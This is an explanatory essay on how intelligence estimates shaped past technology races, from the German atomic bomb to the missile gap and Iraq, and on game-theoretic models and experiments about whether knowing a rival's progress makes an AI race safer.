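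Intelligence agencies could measure their own accuracy, because they also have the estimates that have not been released. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, argues that scoring estimates is more practical and more useful than most people assume. For AI, an agency could start with forecasts it can check within months, such as when a laboratory will release its next model and how well the model will do on a named test. Poor scores on those forecasts would be a reason to doubt the agency's longer-term ones, though good scores would not prove that it was right about a secret project.

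## How have estimates of technology races been used and misused?

Wrong estimates do harm when leaders believe them, but leaders have also ignored good estimates, exaggerated weak ones and asked for estimates after making up their minds. To tell these cases apart, it helps to separate what collectors reported, what analysts concluded, what leaders said in public and what they decided.

### The German atomic bomb

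In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter contained little intelligence beyond the fact that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that a senior German official's son worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were studying uranium. The fear came mainly from what Germany was capable of. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Its army did start a uranium project that year.

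In June 1942 Roosevelt approved an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb, which became the Manhattan Project. Hitler decided against a similar effort that month, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, and the army needed the materials and workers sooner. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor, but on a small scale.

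Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian who edited scientific publications in Berlin, knew most of Germany's leading physicists and secretly reported to MI6. Arnold Kramish's biography of him, *The Griffin* (1986), credits him with telling London that the Germans were making little progress towards an atomic bomb. MI6 has kept its file on Rosbaud closed, so historians can't say exactly what he reported or how much it mattered. The British also used open sources. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, read the lecture lists that German universities published and found most of his former colleagues teaching their usual courses. By January 1944 British analysts had concluded that German work amounted to small-scale academic research.

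General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that. He thought a mistake could lose the war, and he had some of the troops who landed in Normandy carry radiation detectors in case the Germans had spread radioactive poison on the beaches. He also sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find German laboratories and question their staff. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, learned from the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker that Germany had no bomb and that its researchers were about where the Americans had been in 1942. Groves kept looking until April 1945, when Allied troops seized most of Germany's uranium ore and Alsos found a small experimental reactor that had never worked.

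The Manhattan Project continued because its leaders had never wanted the bomb only to counter Germany. In May 1943 the committee in charge discussed where to use the first one and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. By late 1944 the government had spent most of the project's eventual two-billion-dollar budget, its plants were close to producing usable material, and it expected to have to invade Japan. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

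Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and departed on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience. In 1985 he wrote that colleagues who agreed with him stayed because they were curious about the science, hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. The security services suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and as a condition of leaving he agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues.

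Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of American economic output in 1944. But they accept that the scientists were right to urge a sprint given how little they knew. An informant in Berlin in 1942 could have reported Hitler's decision but could not have guaranteed that Hitler would stick to it. Better intelligence in 1944 would probably have changed very little. Scientists at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though everyone there knew the German threat was over.

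### The missile gap

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed as an ICBM. American radar had tracked some of the rocket's test flights, so analysts knew that it worked. They did not know how many the Soviets were building, so they guessed what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders wanted. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged high guesses by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

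| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | Joint estimate | 100 in 1960; perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| January 1960 | Air Force | More than 800 by 1963 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

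In 1961, the Soviet Union had four launchers at Plesetsk, its only operational ICBM base, and a couple more at its test range. Even the lowest forecast, from the Army and Navy, was about ten times too high.

Each armed service favoured an estimate of Soviet missile strength that suited its budget. The Air Force would operate most of the missiles and bombers that a Soviet lead seemed to call for, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The services also disagreed in good faith, because the photographs were incomplete. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union and found almost no deployed missiles when one was shot down on 1 May 1960, ending the flights. Curtis LeMay, a senior Air Force general, argued that the missiles were in places the planes hadn't photographed, and nobody could disprove it.

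Politicians and journalists cited the highest figures and left out the disagreement about them. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, accused the administration of manipulating the estimates to make the Soviets look weaker. Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not publish the U-2 photographs, which might have calmed the debate.

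Historians still argue about how much Kennedy knew. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed him that July. According to a CIA history by John Helgerson, when Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. The agencies' forecasts still showed the Soviets pulling ahead in 1961. Kennedy therefore presented a contested and mistaken forecast as certain, but he did not invent the threat.

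Satellite photographs corrected the error. In August 1960 the Air Force recovered the first film from Corona, a secret photographic satellite, and that single mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The existing Soviet missile was so large that it needed a railway line and a huge launch pad, which would have made a base hard to miss. As later satellites photographed the suspected areas, analysts ruled them out one after another.

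Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM program was in trouble. Much of this came second-hand from a friend, a marshal of artillery, and on its own it could have been wrong or planted. The satellites could show only that there were no missiles in the places they had photographed, but Penkovsky gave analysts a reason to think there were few anywhere else. In September 1961 they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said they expected no marked increase in the coming months. The following month a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. The Soviets arrested Penkovsky in 1962 and executed him the next year.

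Belfield and Ruhl repeat Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the 1961 estimate, made when he was a nuclear war planner, counted exactly four Soviet missiles. The declassified text gives a wider range, so analysts were less certain than he suggests, but their estimate was still accurate enough to settle the political argument.

The correction did much less to slow American weapons programs. In early 1961 Kennedy sped up two of them, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, and his administration settled on about a thousand Minutemen after learning that the gap didn't exist. Belfield and Ruhl blame the missile gap for hastening the arrival of ICBMs. It probably did, though the Air Force had been developing its first one as a top priority since the mid-1950s. President Johnson told an audience in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown how far off the earlier guesses were,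 and that the country had built things it didn't need.

### Team B

In the 1970s critics complained that American estimates of Soviet strength were too low. After Wohlstetter argued in a 1974 article that the CIA had long underestimated Soviet missile deployments, a board of outside advisers to the president asked for a rival assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in May 1976. Three panels of outsiders received the same secret files as the government's analysts. One studied Soviet air defence and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and is usually what people mean by Team B.

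The panel had no new intelligence, so its conclusions could differ only if its members read the old material differently. The organisers said they had picked people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and accused CIA analysts of assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235.

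The agencies had little evidence that the Soviets could find American submarines by means other than sound. Pipes's panel found it hard to understand the lack of a deployed system after so much research, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one already. An analyst who reasons this way can treat both finding a system and not finding one as signs of the same threat. The panel had reason to complain, though, because the Navy had refused to share its data with either side.

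Pipes never accepted that the exercise had failed. In 2003 he said that his panel had dealt with one question, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that later evidence had proved the panel right. The historian Derek Leebaert agrees, citing Russian sources, though he concedes that the report contained mistakes. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020), who was a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, also defends Wohlstetter's work from the period and credits it with showing that the United States had not driven the arms race.

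The defenders are right that the CIA had also made serious underestimates. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military, mainly because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make. Its estimate of the number of weapons barely changed, so the revision implied an inefficient economy as much as a more dangerous army.

Most of the later evidence counted against the panel. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, when Pipes and his colleagues had warned of a rapid build-up. After the Cold War, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officers and found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. The political scientist Richard Betts traces much of the quarrel to confusion between two kinds of intention. Soviet generals did plan to attack hard if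 war came, as Pipes said, but Soviet political leaders were trying to avoid a nuclear war, as his critics said.

The agencies' joint estimate, completed that December, was grimmer than the previous one, and the panel's findings reached newspapers soon after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election. Supporters of a military build-up used the findings for years. The findings' effect on spending is hard to isolate, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 gave Carter and then Reagan another reason to spend more.

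### Iraq

In the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American leaders stated their conclusion about the country's weapons before the intelligence agencies had written a joint estimate. In August 2002 Vice President Cheney declared that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Senators asked for an estimate in September, analysts put it together in about three weeks, and Congress authorised the war ten days later.

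Most agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program, and Energy Department specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The analysts had little recent information, because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. Many of them had also learned not to trust Iraqi denials after inspectors in 1991 discovered a much larger nuclear program than the agencies had expected.

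The claim about mobile germ laboratories came largely from Curveball, an Iraqi engineer whose story proved false. He had told it to German intelligence, which passed reports to the Pentagon but kept him away from American interviewers. The only American official who had met him before the war warned colleagues about him shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the story to the UN in February 2003. According to the US Senate intelligence committee's report of July 2004, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that those in power were probably not very interested in whether he knew what he was talking about.

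The journalist James Risen described better sources in *State of War* (2006). In his account, the CIA sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi scientists to ask them privately about the weapons programs. One, a doctor in Ohio, visited her brother in Baghdad in September 2002, and he told her that the nuclear program had been dead since 1991. Risen writes that all the relatives brought back similar answers and that the CIA did not pass these on to policymakers. The doctor told Risen her story herself, so that part is better supported than his claim about the other relatives. Even if analysts suspected that frightened scientists would deny the program to their own families, they should have told their readers about the denials and counted them as weak evidence.

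Postwar inspectors confirmed in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Senate committee concluded that the underlying reports did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. It blamed a shared assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their views. A 2008 report by the committee, which most of its Republican members opposed, found that President Bush and Vice President Cheney had made some claims that the intelligence contradicted, including that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists.

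In Britain, the committee that drafts the government's intelligence assessments called its information on Iraqi weapons "sporadic and patchy" in March 2002. Six months later, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword to a public dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Lord Butler's official review, published in July 2004, found that the dossier had made the strongest claims the available intelligence could support and had left out warnings about how limited that intelligence was, but it found no deliberate distortion.

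Governments still had a chance to correct the mistake. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, reported that the inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program.

### When governments bend intelligence

Joshua Rovner, an American political scientist, rejects the official verdict that pressure didn't matter. In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he defines politicisation as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Policymakers may pressure agencies, or analysts may slant their own findings. The usual result, he says, is unrealistic confidence in patchy evidence, because hedged estimates don't help anyone win an argument. That fits Blair's dossier, which repeated the committee's conclusions but left out much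 of its doubt.

Rovner calls his explanation the oversell model. It requires a leader who has publicly committed to a disputed policy, and a domestic group whose opposition could wreck that policy. Secret intelligence carries special authority with such a group, so the leader is tempted to exaggerate it. An agency that then openly disagrees embarrasses the leader, who therefore has a reason to press it to agree. In his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-policy relations and the problem of politicization*, the basis for his book *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Rovner found that these domestic pressures explained politicisation better than the personalities involved or the way governments organised their agencies.

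Team B fits the model fairly well. In 1976 President Ford was defending his policy of easing tensions with Moscow against Ronald Reagan, his challenger for the Republican nomination. Ford's officials let the policy's critics write a competing assessment. Rovner regards that decision as indirect politicisation. The missile gap fits less well because a challenger and his allies in the press did most of the exaggerating. The sitting president had intelligence that might have helped him, but he kept it secret.

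*Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (Rovner, 2012) attributes the flawed estimates on Iraq to a complete collapse in relations between agencies and policymakers. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, gives pressure a smaller role in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He points out that French and German intelligence also believed Iraq had banned weapons, although their governments opposed the war. American officials pushed hardest for evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and the CIA largely resisted that pressure. Jervis makes a strong case about why analysts believed in the weapons, but he is weaker on why they sounded so sure, which Rovner's model explains best.

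### Claims of an AI race with China

American officials and companies now regularly describe AI as a race that the United States must win against China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 action plan. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, also sees a barely controlled race between the two superpowers, and another between a handful of companies.

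Many of the people who make the claim would gain from the policies it supports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the claim through a decade of lobbying. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which had won Pentagon contracts. Opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI cited competition with China when it argued for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

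The clearest attempt to influence intelligence officials came in 2017. According to The New Yorker, as recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Unlike an ordinary reader of a newspaper advertisement, he was in a position to check the claim.

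People with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. Altman had a motive to exaggerate, but so did Szilard, who wanted money for uranium research. Some of the critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic uses the same race to argue for tighter controls. When people can so easily use a claim to support opposite policies, they have usually stopped debating whether it is true.

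The claim also combines three propositions. One is that China's models are close behind, which public tests support. Another is that China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first, which specialists dispute. The third is that whoever reaches AGI first will gain overwhelming power, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. It assumes that AI will speed up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing, that this lead will produce decisive new weapons, and that the leader will be able to control its own systems. Chinese benchmark scores are evidence only for the first proposition, though people often cite them as if they supported all three.

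Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts the possibility behind the third, that AI might at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent. He objects to the second, arguing that American actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, say the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing, at least in public, but warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. They add that Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell some of its better chips to China is hard to reconcile with an all-out American race.

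In 2022, when some in Washington were warning of an "AI gap", Belfield and Ruhl compared it to the missile gap. They pointed to American leads in chips, research and talent. They also cited the engineer Missy Cummings, who argued that AI advances are easy to fake, so one country might waste money copying an ability its rival never had. Some of their evidence is now dated because Chinese developers have come much closer, but their main point has held up, since the best American models are still ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also reports evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. It recommends that any government-led project put substantial intelligence resources into finding out how advanced Chinese AI really is.

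The United States has imagined some advances by its rivals, but it has also underestimated real ones, such as the Soviet bomb project, Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and DeepSeek's work before it released R1. A government that dismissed every warning from an interested party would have dismissed some correct ones. These failures are a good reason to keep looking and to plan for being wrong, but they don't make a secret Chinese lead any more likely. Pipes's panel went wrong on submarine detection by treating a threat it couldn't rule out as one it had reason to expect.

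American agencies may also find it hard to report that there is no race. The president has publicly committed to winning one, the policy is controversial, and the evidence about China's aims is ambiguous. These conditions are close to those in Rovner's model. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence officers are learning from recent firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. That would discourage them from reporting unwelcome conclusions on any subject. No published evidence shows that officials have distorted an estimate of Chinese AI, but such estimates are secret, and the public learned only after the invasion of Iraq how officials had handled the intelligence.

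The argument over the missile gap ended because both sides agreed on what a missile base would look like. Analysts have no such agreement on what would show that China is racing. Transformer suggests one sign, that Beijing would have to bring the country's computing power under central control, and reports that it has made no concerted move to do so. That is useful evidence against a secret state project. But the United States hasn't centralised its computing power either, so an analyst in Beijing who relied on that sign would conclude that the Americans aren't racing.

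## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

An accurate account of how far a rival's AI program had got could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the account showed, who else knew it and how quickly it arrived. Economists and political scientists have studied the question with mathematical models in which each competitor does whatever serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. The competitors' choices form an equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only its own choice, and researchers treat that equilibrium as a prediction of how the race will go.

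### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared as a journal article in 2016. It describes several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

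A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams and ranges from 0 to 1. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

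(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, as does *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates the model before extending it.

If enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and therefore an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 gives a 40 percent chance. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance, and any lead of 0.5 or more removes the danger. Learning the same fact about a rival is therefore less dangerous when less depends on winning. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers could pledge part of any enormous future profits to good causes. If each pledged half to causes it valued as highly as its own success, enmity would in effect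 halve, and a small lead would allow twice as much safety.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, which they call private information, each team knows only its own. In the third, which they call public information, each team also knows every other team's. Two rivals with excellent spies would be in the third.

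They assumed that a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners. For two teams with e = 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
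| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Information does harm here because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. Without any information, no team can tell whether it is ahead or behind, so every team chooses the same moderate or high level of safety. With private information, a team that knows it is weak takes risks while a strong one can be careful, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. With public information, even two strong teams take risks if they are close in capability. When µ is 4, the chance that both teams have a capability below 0.5 is less than 2 percent, but the chance that they are within 0.5 of each other is about 23 percent.

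Public information can become safer than private information when enmity is low. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the average risk is 56 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know everyone's. Complete ignorance remains the safest condition, but no government could arrange it. In 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to complete ignorance. Developers now test their own models constantly, so it is more useful to compare private and public information.

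These results depend on several assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, regardless of luck. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't pause, sign an agreement or attack its rival.

### When only one side has a spy

None of the three conditions covers spying that is secret and benefits only one side, though spying is usually secret and may be one-sided. But the assumptions of *Racing to the Precipice* are enough to work out what happens if one team learns its rival's capability without the rival suspecting it. The table shows the risk when a leader with a capability of 0.8 faces a strong or a weak laggard, with e = 1 and µ = 1.

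| Who knows what | Laggard at 0.6 | Laggard at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each team knows only its own capability | 60% | 60% |
| Both teams know both capabilities | 80% | 40% |
| The leader secretly learns the laggard's | 50% | 30% |
| The laggard secretly learns the leader's | 80% | 60% |

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, whoever it is facing. If its spies report that the laggard's capability is 0.6, it can work out that the laggard will score 0.3, so it can raise its safety to almost 0.5 and still win. If the laggard has the spies instead, it learns that the leader will score 0.4, and it can win by cutting its safety from 0.3 to just under 0.2. The weak laggard couldn't win even with no precautions, so it gains nothing from spying.

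In this simple case, a spy who works for the leader makes the race safer, and one who works for the laggard makes it more dangerous or leaves it unchanged. The calculation holds only while the spying stays secret, because a team that suspected it would probably change its safety level. It also assumes that the leader responds to good news by being more careful, but a real government might try to widen its lead instead.

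### How luck changes the result

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but allowed the weaker side to win by luck. A team that is ahead in score by k wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × k)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55 percent if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

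Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that level, the race is safer if the teams know each other's capabilities. Cutting corners then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so two teams that know they are close have little reason to do it. A team that knows only that it is weak still cuts corners, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system. Above m = 6, the extra danger from public information isn't always large. For a race without luck and the same µ and enmity, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

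Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers learn how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 they were much more certain, and American spending rose sharply. Information about a rival's position would therefore do more harm late in a race than early in it.

A spy might also discover that a particular method works. The spy's government would then know how to win as well as how far ahead its rival was, which could make the race more decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of competition between states, suggests that certainty about the capability needed for superintelligence might encourage a confident leader to race.

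Some of the historical examples support Emery-Xu and colleagues better than others. Sputnik is a good example of a close public race. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program low priority until the Soviet launch of October 1957. He then made it a priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to show that a state may take risks when it wrongly thinks it is far behind, although the United States kept building missiles after it learned of the error. They also treat South Africa's secret nuclear weapons as a case in which secrecy prevented a race between close rivals, but South Africa was far behind both superpowers, so the case is weak evidence about close races.

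The model sets each state's information at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that future work should let states choose whether to spy or to publish. That choice would matter a great deal here, because a state that expected spies might hide or exaggerate its capability, and its rival would have to decide how much to believe.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Governments and companies can also react to each other as a race goes on. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and ends once both firms have stopped. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does, but when it is high enough, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too.

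Some AI executives have described their own position this way. When asked at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race always ends by a certain level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing until a disaster happens.

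In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the race would lead to disaster after an average of one year. With their other settings, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The firms tolerate such a long delay because a firm that survives until its rival stops keeps its profits with no further risk of disaster.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the sort that would ever stop. In the same example, both firms may still stop immediately if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, neither firm ever stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping becomes possible again.

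A moderate improvement in intelligence can make a race less safe. When news travels slowly, a firm loses a lot by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so it may as well stop at the agreed time. When news travels faster, it loses less by waiting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast news helps because a firm that stops first can expect a reasonable rival to stop almost at once. The numbers are illustrative, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the results would change if a firm that had stopped could start again.

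*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September after Amodei called for slower development, presents a second model that allows for pauses. In it, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research, and in between they may do either.

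The firms then hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deploying them. A longer period makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If its rival found out after two months, the lead would be only one month.

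A spy who reported on unreleased AI systems would shorten that lag, so in this model good intelligence helps firms hold back. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden capabilities produce neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them. A developer that used an unreleased system to speed up its own research would benefit sooner, which would make cheating more tempting than the model implies.

The time to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models monitoring under an AI agreement as the parties' computing power grows. In every version of the model that leaves any time to respond, that time is shorter after two years than at the start. A larger lead gives the leader more time, because a cheating follower has to catch up first. But a follower that relies little on the leader's ideas catches up sooner. Intelligence that was fast enough when the agreement began might therefore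 be too slow later.

### What people do when they can see a rival

People may not behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of participants race each other. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the chance of one rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

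Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't significantly predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants, using a statistical model that accounted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 1.8 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

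The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and no longer significant when the researchers left out the participant's first move. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the pattern seems to reverse, with each extra step of lead raising the odds by about 19 percent. People who were ahead because they had taken risks may have kept taking them.

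The experiment can't show whether information made the race safer, because every participant could see what the opponent had done. The setback also affected only the person who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that harms everyone. But if officials respond to a rival the way the participants did, a true report that the rival had skipped its safety tests could lead their own side to skip them too.

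Earlier evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three people who had run 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Spying was widespread, and the theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Even when players agreed to slow down, they often deceived each other.

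This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because it relies on the memories of the organisers, who had helped design the game. Unlike in the simple race model, players on the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, so a large lead didn't necessarily calm them.

### Which discoveries calm a rival

The most reassuring discovery would probably be that a rival has no secret project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the case for racing normally assumes that another country is racing or soon will be. Without that assumption, there is much less reason to hurry. But some advocates of racing think it is best to race whatever the other side does, because a country that races alone wins everything. A government that accepted this view would treat the absence of a foreign project as an opportunity. The paper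 disputes the view because racing also increases the danger to the winner.

A large lead should also make both sides more cautious if neither would rather risk disaster than lose. The leader has time to be careful, and the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, partly supports this. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A desperate laggard may gamble, or attack as players did in the simulation games.

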